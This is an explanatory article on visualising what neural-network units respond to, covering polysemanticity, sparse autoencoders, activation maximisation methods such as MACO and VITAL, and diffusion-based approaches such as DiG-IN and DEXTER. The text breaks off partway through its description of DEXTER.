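# Generating images and descriptions of what neural network units respond to

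## What is a unit, and what would count as explaining what it responds to?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and outputs a score for each entry on a fixed list of categories, such as "bicycle" or "parrot". Between the photograph and the scores, the network computes thousands of intermediate quantities, and nobody chose in advance what any of them should measure. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they measure. One of its long-standing methods is to represent what one of these quantities responds to with a handful of photographs, a synthetic image or a sentence.

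An imaginary image classifier with a thousand categories processes a photograph in stages, called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A unit is a single component of a layer whose output a researcher can measure, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given photograph. In many classifiers, a unit is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so it outputs a grid of numbers. Researchers then average the grid or treat each position separately. Suppose a late layer has 512 units, and unit 217 has an activation of 0 for a photograph of an empty beach and 6 for one of a bicycle leaning against a wall. An explanation of unit 217 has to account for its activations across all the photographs one might feed in.

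The activations of the whole layer for a photograph x form a list, a(x) = (a₁(x), …, a₅₁₂(x)). A direction is a weighted combination of these units, v₁a₁(x) + … + v₅₁₂a₅₁₂(x), where v₁ to v₅₁₂ are the chosen weights. Unit 217 is the direction with weight 1 in place 217 and 0 everywhere else, so most techniques for explaining a unit also work for any direction. A person can also start with pictures of stripes and look for the direction that separates them from other pictures, which is the first step of a method called TCAV. Directions matter because the next layer also takes weighted sums of this layer's activations, so nothing in training forces the network to represent each recognisable thing with its own unit.

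### Units that respond to several things

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an "ideal" classifier in which each unit would fire only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. In real classifiers, some units respond to several different things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) relays examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 near the output of ResNet50, a widely used classifier. One unit responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Suppose unit 217 is also polysemantic and responds to bicycle wheels, somewhat less to halved oranges, and also to parrots.

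This mixing can arise even when a layer has more units than it needs. Suppose a wheel produces the activations (1, 1) in a pair of units and a parrot produces (1, −1). The first unit responds equally to both, but no information is lost, because half the sum of the activations recovers the wheel and half the difference recovers the parrot. A function that cuts off negative values makes such codes harder to use, which pushes training somewhat towards one unit per thing, though *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that polysemantic units still occur.

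In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating this as the same thing as polysemanticity. For example, two units can represent three things if the things are assigned directions 120 degrees apart. A photograph with only a wheel then gives a reading of 1 along the wheel direction and −0.5 along the other two, and the cut-off at zero removes those false readings. A photograph with a wheel and a parrot gives 0.5 for each, half of what it should. The scheme works well as long as the things rarely occur together, and a layer of hundreds of units has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

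If meaning lies along directions, one can go looking for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on recorded activations of the first. It rebuilds each list of activations as a sum,

a(x) ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ,

where b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction, each f is a strength of zero or more, and m is usually much larger than the number of units. Training penalises both the error of the rebuilt list and the use of many non-zero strengths at once, so that only a few components are active for any one photograph. Each component is an SAE feature. With luck, one SAE feature in the imaginary classifier would respond to wheels and another to parrots, both of them drawing on unit 217. The price is that one now explains the parts of an approximation to the network.

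### How common is the mixing?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour is mostly unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, took part in the early studies of InceptionV1, the image classifier with the most famous polysemantic unit, which responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a news report on the essay, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now holds that the unit responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. A shared shape could also explain why unit 217 responds to wheels and halved oranges, since both have lines radiating from a centre, but it would not explain the unit's response to parrots.

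Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret when researchers first studied them. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions of the network, units covered broader categories, such as one car unit for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict units that respond to unrelated things. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining apparent mixing to units that branch out as they learn. One unit in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The essay also gives a rough audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each unit's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% have one main job, 7% have two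 related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had put the interpretable share in an older model at about 1.7%.

These percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, as Cammarata acknowledges. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, that whether a unit is called polysemantic can depend on how one defines a single concept. They find that most units they studied in a newer Qwen model have one role or one dominant role, and that some are mixed.

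Separating what makes a unit fire from what it then contributes resolves part of the disagreement. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at contributions in language models. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in a Llama model pushes the output towards the word "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. That contribution is simple, but a collection of the texts that activate the unit would still look like a jumble, and the automated description of when it fires does not mention John. Because the 1% figure measures contributions, it is less reassuring than it sounds for anyone who wants to show what a unit responds to.

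Others doubt that the evidence fully supports the essay's title. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings is understood. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the results would hold on gibberish or on prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. Tigges and colleagues had found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units a model needs for each word or word-piece falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number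 of units rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures show how many units one would have to read, but give little evidence of how many meanings each one has. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

Support for single units also comes from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that units are as sparse a basis for tracing a language model's computations as SAE features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running state passed between a language model's layers but not in the units themselves, where interference would cause too much noise. Nearly all of this work concerns language models. For image classifiers, the support comes largely from one retrained architecture, and the late layers are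 still messy when Cammarata retrains the original InceptionV1 design. A method for explaining image units should therefore be able to handle a unit like 217.

### Three kinds of evidence about one unit

An explanation of what unit 217 responds to usually names a concept. A concept is something a person can recognise, and researchers represent it by a set of images (two hundred photographs of wheels) or by a phrase ("spoked wheels"). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the word more widely, for anything that plays such a role in a network, whether or not people have a natural description for it, and says that concepts without one are underexplored. If unit 217 responds to a texture that has no name, any phrase describing it will be approximate.

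The easiest evidence to collect is a set of dataset examples, the real inputs that activate the unit most strongly. A researcher runs, say, 50,000 photographs through the classifier, sorts them by the activation of unit 217 and keeps the top nine. Suppose all nine show bicycles in city streets. The researcher cannot tell from them which part of the image mattered, because the wheels, the rider and the tarmac appear together in all of them. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of mixed units, ranks positions within images instead of whole images, so each example is a region. That would single out the wheel, but the researcher still wouldn't know whether the roundness, the spokes or the shine of the rim made the difference.

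It is hard to choose how many examples to keep. The oranges may begin at rank 40 and the parrots at rank 200, so the top nine photographs would show neither. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem with keeping every image above some activation threshold. When strong activations are rare, the images that pass tend to crowd just above the threshold, so a small change in it can add or remove many of them and change what the unit appears to mean. Whichever rule is used, the examples cannot show that a unit responds to parrots if the collection contains no parrots.

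Activation maximisation generates an image by adjusting an input step by step so that the chosen unit responds more strongly. The result, called a feature visualisation, does not depend on what a collection of images happens to contain. For unit 217 it might be a field of bright lines radiating from dark centres, with no street, rider or rim. That would be evidence that the lines are enough to activate the unit, which the nine photographs could not provide. But the image shows an extreme, and Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, record the criticism that such images can miss features that bring a unit to, for instance, 70% of its maximum. If parrots activate unit 217 to that level, they may never appear in its feature visualisation.

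Descriptions are the third kind. Usually a language model receives the dataset examples and writes a phrase that seems to cover them, here perhaps "bicycles in urban settings". Phrases are quick to read and easy to search, which matters when one layer has 512 units, but they miss whatever the examples miss. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey this practice for language models in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. They warn that these descriptions are more plausible than other explanations but not guaranteed to be accurate, that they change with the prompt and the model that writes them, and that they are often too broad. For unit 217, "round objects" would include plates and coins, for which the activation might be 0, and "wheels" would leave out the oranges.

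### Faithfulness and intelligibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the unit does, whether or not it looks convincing. It is intelligible if it gives a person an idea of what the unit responds to. "Bicycles in urban settings" is intelligible but wrong for unit 217. A printout of every weight that feeds into the unit is faithful, but nobody could tell from it what the unit responds to. Asking people to predict a unit's responses can test for both properties together. Borowski and colleagues did this by showing people images that represented a unit and asking which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

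Zhou and colleagues express the conflict between the standards as a problem about probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, s(x) the activation it produces, and q the distribution from which one draws the images that will serve as the explanation. For faithfulness, the average of s over q should reach some target. For intelligibility, q should stay close to p, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over q of log(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q favours images that are rare in nature. The closest q that meets the target is

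q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x)),

where a higher target means a larger β. With β = 0 the formula returns ordinary photographs, which carry no information about the unit. With β = 1, a close-up of a wheel with activation 6 gains a factor of e⁴, about 55, over an equally common street scene with activation 2. As β grows the activation swamps p, and the images drift towards whatever drives the unit hardest, which can be fine-grained noise that no viewer could interpret.

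Both the activation target and closeness to p are proxies. A set of only bicycles could meet the activation target. Closeness to p brings the oranges back in, but partly depending on how often people photograph them. Looking natural is also different from being intelligible, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images may hide unnatural patterns that affect the model.

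The formula needs some version of p, which image generators now supply. A diffusion model is a generator trained to remove noise that has been added to real photographs. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it has produced a new image. A text prompt can steer these steps, and so can the activation of unit 217. The results look far more like photographs than images made by adjusting pixels directly. But in the generator's training photographs, spokes are mostly on bicycles and bicycles are mostly in streets, so the generator tends to add a bicycle and a street. The viewer cannot tell from the image alone which details the unit responds to and which ones the generator added.

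Preference-based training changes the generator's weights. The generator produces two images from the same prompt, a judge marks one as better, and training makes images like that one more probable and images like the other less probable. Over many pairs, the output moves towards whatever the judge favours. The judge can be a person or a measurement. For example, the better of two images for the prompt "a wheel" can be the one that gives unit 217 the higher activation. Nobody has to specify what makes an image better, so nobody controls how the generator satisfies the judge, and a change too slight for a viewer to notice can win the comparison as easily as clearer spokes.

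## How is an image optimised to excite a unit?

Activation maximisation changes an image to excite a unit, while the weights learned in training stay fixed. It requires only the classifier, not an image generator or a collection of photographs, because one can calculate how the unit's activation would change if any single pixel became slightly brighter. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the technique in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* and tried it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images.

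Write s(x) for the activation of unit 217 on an image x. The image to look for is

x* = argmax over x of [ s(x) − λR(x) ],

where R(x) is a penalty that should be larger for less natural images and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, far too many to try every combination. Gradient ascent improves a single image little by little instead.

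It usually starts from random noise. The classifier processes the noise, and a calculation that runs backwards from unit 217 to the input gives the gradient, a list with one slope for each of the 150,528 numbers. A slope is the rate at which the objective would rise if that number alone increased. All the numbers then move at once:

x ← x + η · ∇[ s(x) − λR(x) ],

where ∇ stands for the gradient and η for the step size. With η = 0.5, a red value with slope 0.02 goes up by 0.01, and a blue value with slope −0.04 goes down by 0.02. The slopes hold only near the current image, so the new image goes through the classifier again, and the loop runs for hundreds or thousands of steps.

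Gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum, so Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starting points per unit. To their surprise, most runs produced roughly the same pattern. Their networks were small, and this result does not hold for every unit of a large classifier.

The same loop works for a class such as "bicycle", where s can be the raw score or the probability the classifier computes from all the scores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better images from the raw score. The probability of "bicycle" also rises when the scores of all other classes fall, so an image can get a high probability without looking much like a bicycle.

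### An optimum that natural images never reach

Without a limit on the image x, increasing its contrast could be enough to raise many activations. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after every step to the average length of the training images (length is the square root of the sum of squared values). For a unit in the first layer, the best input of a given length is proportional to the unit's weights.

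Suppose a first-layer unit computes 3a + 4b, where a is the strength of a broad change from dark to light across a small patch and b is the strength of a fine checkerboard. The optimisation starts at (a, b) = (1, 0), where the activation is 3. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so a step with η = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with activation 4.0. A second step, followed by the same rescaling, gives about (0.88, 0.48), with activation 4.6. The process converges to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5, the maximum for an input of length 1.

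Now suppose that in natural images a varies between −0.9 and 0.9, but b only between −0.1 and 0.1. The highest natural activation is 3 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 3.1. If a and b are independent and uniformly distributed over these ranges, a accounts for about 98% of the variation in the unit's activation. Yet the optimised input is mostly checkerboard, and b supplies 3.2 of its total activation of 5. The optimised input shows the unit's weights correctly, but it doesn't show what excites the unit in photographs.

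One remedy is to scale a and b by their natural ranges, requiring (a/0.9)² + (b/0.1)² = 1 instead of a length of 1. The best input is then about (0.89, 0.015), with activation 2.7, and consists almost entirely of the broad change. Nobody can write down the natural range of every pattern in real images, so researchers use rough substitutes.

### Why the unpenalised image looks like noise

Photographs contain mostly broad variation and relatively little fine detail, so the checkerboard in the example illustrates a general problem. If each of the 150,528 numbers has a slope of 0.001 in size, moving each by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation increases it by about 1.5. A viewer would barely notice the change to the image. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that the same sensitivity underlies adversarial examples, which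 are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer.

The structure of the network makes it especially easy for optimisation to produce fine patterns. Many classifiers shrink the image by applying a filter only at every second position. If the filter is three pixels wide, successive applications cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7. Pixel 3 then receives gradient from two applications and pixel 4 from only one, so the gradient alternates between strong and weak. In two dimensions this makes a checkerboard, and each such layer adds its own. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation but say they do not fully understand the noise. They also found that running the optimisation for long enough tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, although the fine patterns obscure it.

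### What the simple remedies do

The size penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values. At each step it pulls every value towards zero in proportion to its size, so values stay large only where the classifier's slopes keep counteracting that pull. This prevents extreme contrast but does not control which pattern appears. In the example, the maximum of 3a + 4b − λ(a² + b²) is at a = 3/(2λ), b = 4/(2λ). With λ = 2.5 that is (0.6, 0.8) again, and other values of λ only make the same mixture stronger or weaker.

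Total variation depends on the pattern because it adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of only 1. Penalising total variation therefore discourages fine checkerboards and favours smooth areas, but it also penalises every real edge. If unit 217 responds to thin spokes, a heavy penalty will blur or remove them.

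With random shifts, the program moves the image by a few pixels before each step, often rotates and rescales it slightly, and computes the gradient for the altered version. Over many steps, this favours images that excite the unit strongly on average across the alterations. A checkerboard shifted by one pixel turns into its own negative, so in the example the term 4b becomes −4b about half the time and averages out to zero. The broad change hardly differs after the shift, so 3a remains, and an object such as a wheel survives for the same reason.

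Another remedy changes which numbers gradient ascent adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the whole picture once to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform converts pixels into the strengths and positions of these waves, and its inverse converts them back. Olah and colleagues adjust the waves instead of the pixels, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images. They also recombine the colour channels so that they no longer vary together. In the example, the scaled quantities are u = a/0.9 and v = b/0.1, and the activation is 2.7u + 0.4v. A step with η = 0.1 now changes a by about 0.24 and b by 0.004, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 before.

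The change of coordinates doesn't rule out any image, so fine patterns can still appear if the gradient keeps pushing towards them. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima, but it seemed to reduce fine patterns even when they used no other remedy.

### From DeepDream to a standard recipe

Noisy results limited the method for several years. In the Google blog post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) showed recognisable bananas that had started as noise, and explained that this works only with some constraint, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. Their images for "dumbbell" included muscular arms, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Activation maximisation can expose this kind of training flaw.

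The same post introduced the technique that became known as DeepDream. It starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a whole layer already detects in it, so a cloud that looks slightly like a bird gradually looks more like one. The result depends heavily on the starting picture. In the post's examples, towers appeared on horizons, and birds and insects appeared in leaves.

Olah and colleagues combined these ideas into a method that later work treats as the baseline. They ran 2,560 optimisation steps in the scaled Fourier coordinates. At each step they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding.

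For units that respond to more than one thing, they also optimised several images together, with a diversity term that lowers the objective when the images resemble one another. A single optimised image for one unit in GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. For unit 217, a diversity term might bring out the oranges or the parrots. A diversity term can also force in unrelated details, because the images have to differ somehow.

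### MACO: natural frequencies by construction

The 2017 recipe works less well on larger and newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used it to make images for every class of a vision transformer, a classifier that divides a picture into patches and exchanges information between them. On average, these images had much more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. The researchers had not seen this in older networks, and adding more random transformations did not fix it.

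Their method, MACO, removes the choice of how strong each wave should be. A wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, and experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO goes through these steps:

1. It computes the average magnitude r of every wave over a large set of natural images, once and for all.
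2. It gives each wave a phase φ and builds the image x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ)), where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform.
3. It takes a random crop, covering about a quarter of the image on average, and adds a little random noise.
4. It computes the gradient of the activation with respect to φ, updates only φ, and returns to step 2. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps.

MACO has no penalty, so there is no λ to choose. In the example, a and b each have a sign instead of a phase. With their magnitudes fixed at the averages of 0.45 and 0.05, MACO can choose only the signs, and the best choice gives an activation of 3 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.55. The checkerboard can no longer dominate, but the result can activate the unit far less than the strongest natural input, which reaches 3.1.

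MACO also averages the gradients over the run and uses them to make the less important areas of the image transparent. Without this, viewers may read meaning into parts that the optimisation hardly touched.

Besides a study with people, Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 recipe in three automatic tests on 500 images of classes from ImageNet, the photograph collection from which many classifiers learn their thousand categories. MACO's images were closer to real photographs of the class, as measured inside the network, with distances of 1,097 to 1,473 in three networks against 1,815 to 1,837 for the older recipe. MACO also had a lower FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images, though for one network the difference was small (312.7 against 318.2). The third test measured how often six other classifiers recognised the images. For a ResNetV2 network, they recognised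 82–97% of MACO's images and 20–64% of the older recipe's. This test is the most informative, since patterns that exploit one network's quirks should often fail on another.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with parts of the method removed. On one transformer, full MACO gave a class score of 5.1. Removing the transparency, the crops and the noise raised the score to 11.7 but worsened both measures of naturalness. So even when the magnitudes stay fixed, the images that excite an output most are not the ones closest to photographs. They also acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes have to depart from the natural frequencies, which MACO does not allow.

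### VITAL: copying the internal statistics of real images

MACO's images often repeat the same motif everywhere, which natural magnitudes don't prevent. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of about 50 reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For an output class, the references are random photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they are the image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

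VITAL compares activations without regard to where in the image they occur. Suppose a wheel-detecting channel has activations (5, 1, 3, 0) at four positions of the generated image and (0, 2, 1, 0) in a reference image. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs values of equal rank. The targets for the generated image become (2, 0, 1, 0), and the mean squared difference is (9 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 3.5. Gradient descent on this loss, summed over channels and several layers, lowers the excess values. With many references, VITAL averages their sorted lists first. An image with many wheels therefore has a high loss unless the references also contain many wheels.

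Matching alone would also copy the background. If all 50 references for unit 217 show streets, channels that detect tarmac will be active in all of them. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backward through the layers, dividing the unit's activation among earlier components according to how much each contributed. A tarmac channel that is active but contributes nothing to the unit gets a weight near zero. Small penalties on size and total variation, along with random shifts, remove some of the remaining noise.

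The table gives Görgün and colleagues' automatic results for ResNet50. The second column is the share of images that ResNet50 itself assigns to the intended class, and the third is the share that CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, assigns to that class. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses internal statistics but does not work for inner units.

| Images | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP | FID (lower is closer to photographs) |
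|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |

CLIP's results are the strongest evidence for VITAL, because CLIP played no part in making the images. The FID is weaker evidence because it compares internal activations of ResNet50, which are close to what VITAL optimises. MACO's 29.4% is hard to reconcile with the high recognition rates that Fel and colleagues reported, but they used other networks and larger images. In the tests by Görgün and colleagues, raising MACO's resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels cut its ResNet50 figure to 2.1%, so scores of this kind evidently depend a great deal on settings.

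The margin is smaller for inner units. Görgün and colleagues compared generated images for 90 units with the 50 real images that activate each unit most. A VITAL image had about a 56% chance of activating the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen image from those 50, compared with 26% for a MACO image and 31% for an image from the 2017 method. So MACO and the 2017 method, which try to maximise the activation, usually produced less of it than these real images did, at least with these settings.

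VITAL's dependence on its references is also a weakness. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from outside the class to the references, CLIP's recognition of the generated images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet50 still recognised 99.9%. ResNet50's classification is therefore a poor check on whether an image shows the intended class. Like dataset examples, VITAL will miss the parrots if the references for unit 217 contain none. Görgün and colleagues partly address this by grouping a larger set of 1,000 patches and making an image for each group. For one channel, this gave separate images of a mattress and a racing car. Complex scenes are still difficult, and sorting discards information about what belongs where.

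Zhou and colleagues object more generally that every hand-designed constraint on the image, including those of MACO and VITAL, may add a bias from outside the network. For example, the constraint (a/0.9)² + (b/0.1)² = 1 hides the unit's larger weight. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one wants to know how the unit behaves on photographs or on any input.

### From units to directions and SAE features

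The objective can be any quantity with a gradient, so an image can also be optimised for a direction. The sum v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … can increase just because the whole layer becomes more active. *Probing the Probes* (2025) therefore divides it by the length of the layer's activation vector, so that the score depends on how well the activations match the direction's mixture. Its directions are concept activation vectors (CAVs), which separate the activations of concept images from those of random images. Plain optimisation again produced fine noise, which the 2017 transformations reduced.

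For an SAE feature, one attaches the part of the SAE that computes the strengths f₁(x), f₂(x), … to the classifier and maximises one strength. The gradient runs back through the SAE and the classifier to the pixels. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) did this for a ResNet-18 classifier with ten classes, using the size penalty, total variation and random transformations together. For one feature, circles emerged from the noise and then took on the texture of golf balls. This was an easy case, because "golf ball" was one of the ten classes and single features tended to dominate single classes. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) shows such images for SAE features beside those for the most similar single unit, so a reader can judge what the SAE has separated. The same objective can be used with language models. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for the prompt that maximises an SAE feature, though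 a prompt consists of discrete pieces of text and cannot change by small amounts as a pixel can.

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared single channels with SAE features in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They optimised the compressed version of the image that the model works on. Optimising for one channel produced a mixture of eyes, paws, feathers and fur, while SAE features gave clearer images of human figures, roses and cables. Another feature produced strokes from top left to bottom right. Its dataset examples had no object or texture in common, only this diagonal layout, which would have been hard to spot from the examples alone.

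Channels and SAE features needed different penalties. Penalising total variation and smoothing the gradient improved the images for channels, but smoothing made the images for SAE features worse. A penalty that kept the average and spread of the compressed values normal improved the SAE feature images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye after tuning on 30 channels and 30 features, so the comparison is only suggestive.

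The gap between 5 and 3.1 in the worked example also appears here. Two channels with normal ranges of 3–5 and 2.5–3.5 reached 14.3 and 11.7, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski take as a sign that the optimisation had found adversarial patterns. But the diagonal feature also rose far above its normal maximum of 3–4, to 10.6, and its image was clear. For both channels and features, Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from an image that the diffusion model had generated while they amplified the target. Without this starting image, every run ended in noise.

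## How do generative models produce realistic images of what a unit responds to?

A generator trained on millions of photographs captures far more about how they look than a penalty such as total variation, which captures one hand-picked property. Many newer methods therefore use a generator to make the image and let the unit influence the result. Some adjust the generator's input or text prompt. Others intervene at each denoising step, or train the generator to turn a whole layer's activations back into a picture.

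### Searching the generator's input

A generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a code, into an image G(z). In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues used one for activation maximisation by adjusting the code instead of the pixels:

z ← z + η · ∇ s(G(z)).

The search computes the gradient from the unit back through the classifier and the generator, then uses it to adjust the generator's input code while the weights of both networks stay fixed. For unit 217, a step might make a plate look more like a wheel. Fine checkerboards mostly disappear because hardly any code produces them. The search can only find images the generator can make, so it may not be able to find a texture unlike anything in the generator's training photographs.

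*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) applied the idea to the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. It used a variant that, unlike many diffusion models, adds no fresh noise during denoising, so the finished image is fully determined by the starting noise, the encoded prompt and an encoded empty prompt. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one with the empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference. The search adjusts the starting noise and a separate version of both encoded prompts for each step. Each update runs the whole denoising process, measures the unit's activation on the finished image and carries the gradient back through every step. The intermediate results do not fit in a graphics card's memory, so the program recomputes them as needed.

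The search also needs a reasonable starting point. A model that can read images lists the objects in the training photographs that most activate the unit, and Stable Diffusion draws each object. The search begins with the object whose pictures have the highest average activation. For unit 217, that would probably be a bicycle. Because the objects come from the training photographs, the search can miss the same things that the dataset examples miss.

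Augustin and colleagues examined four units in one classifier that all responded to water, and the images generated for each unit showed a different kind of water. Each unit's average activation on its own images was between 12.7 and 18.2, while none of the others averaged more than 2.7 on those images. Someone looking only at photographs of lakes and beaches could easily have given all four units the same label.

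The same search can start from a real photograph, with a penalty for changing the main object. One unit was suspected of making a classifier recognise fiddler crabs by their background. For a photograph of a crab, the unit's activation was 2.24 and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" was 93%. Raising the activation to 5.74 added more sand and increased the confidence to 99%. Lowering it to 0.02 removed the sand, and the confidence fell to 4% although the crab had barely changed. An earlier method that adjusted pixels directly raised the activation to 9.76, but its image was less useful because it contained mostly artificial patterns and the classifier's confidence was zero.

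Augustin and colleagues also searched for images on which two classifiers disagree, and then looked for similar real photographs. A classifier built on CLIP labelled generated pictures of waffles "waffle iron" with almost complete confidence, and it made the same mistake on real photographs of waffles. Checking generated images against photographs takes little effort, and it also works for single units, as long as photographs of the subject exist.

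Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, mostly avoid a separate search for each image. Their method, Vis-Lens, starts from CLIP's summary of a picture, a list of 1,024 numbers. A small network learns to compress these summaries into codes and to rebuild them. During training, a picture with a response r above average is drawn towards one fixed centre in the space of codes, and a picture with a response below average towards another. The permitted spread around the centre is proportional to 1/|r|, so strong responses end up tightly packed and weak ones scattered. To make an image that the unit responds to more, one moves a picture's code z towards the high-response centre μ:

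z′ = αμ + (1 − α)z,

where α is between 0 and 1. The network converts z′ back into a CLIP summary, and Stable Diffusion draws a picture from it.

Most of the evidence for Vis-Lens comes from brain scans, with a second model predicting how brain regions would respond to the new pictures. Zhao and Wang compared it with BrainACTIV, which moves along a single straight line in CLIP's space. When the goal was to lower the response, Vis-Lens did so in all seven regions of the main test, whereas BrainACTIV raised it in four. When the goal was to raise the response, BrainACTIV did better in three regions and tied in one. For artificial networks, Zhao and Wang show a unit that prefers green plants with insects, and another whose images activate it well but do not suggest a clear concept. These two examples are too few to show how well the method works for units like 217. The pictures also cannot reflect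 anything that CLIP's summary leaves out.

### Searching for a prompt

A prompt search could end in a phrase that people can read as well as an image. DiffExplainer, a method by Pennisi and colleagues, looks for the prompt c whose images have the highest average activation:

c* = argmax over c of E[ s(x) ], with x drawn from the images that the generator makes for c.

The prompt here is a soft prompt, which consists of vectors like those the text encoder uses to represent words. The search can move these vectors to positions between words, which usually makes the prompt unreadable.

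Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, force the search to settle on real words. Their method runs through these steps:

1. A sentence with a fixed beginning and one or more blanks goes into BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. A few adjustable vectors in front of the sentence shift BERT's choices.
2. The program picks one word for each blank with a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which gives a definite word but still lets a gradient pass back through the choice.
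3. A lookup table converts the word into the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Words missing from that vocabulary turn into zeros, which are useless as a prompt, so the search learns to avoid them.
4. Stable Diffusion draws the image and the classifier computes the unit's activation. The gradient then adjusts the vectors from step 1, while all the networks stay fixed.

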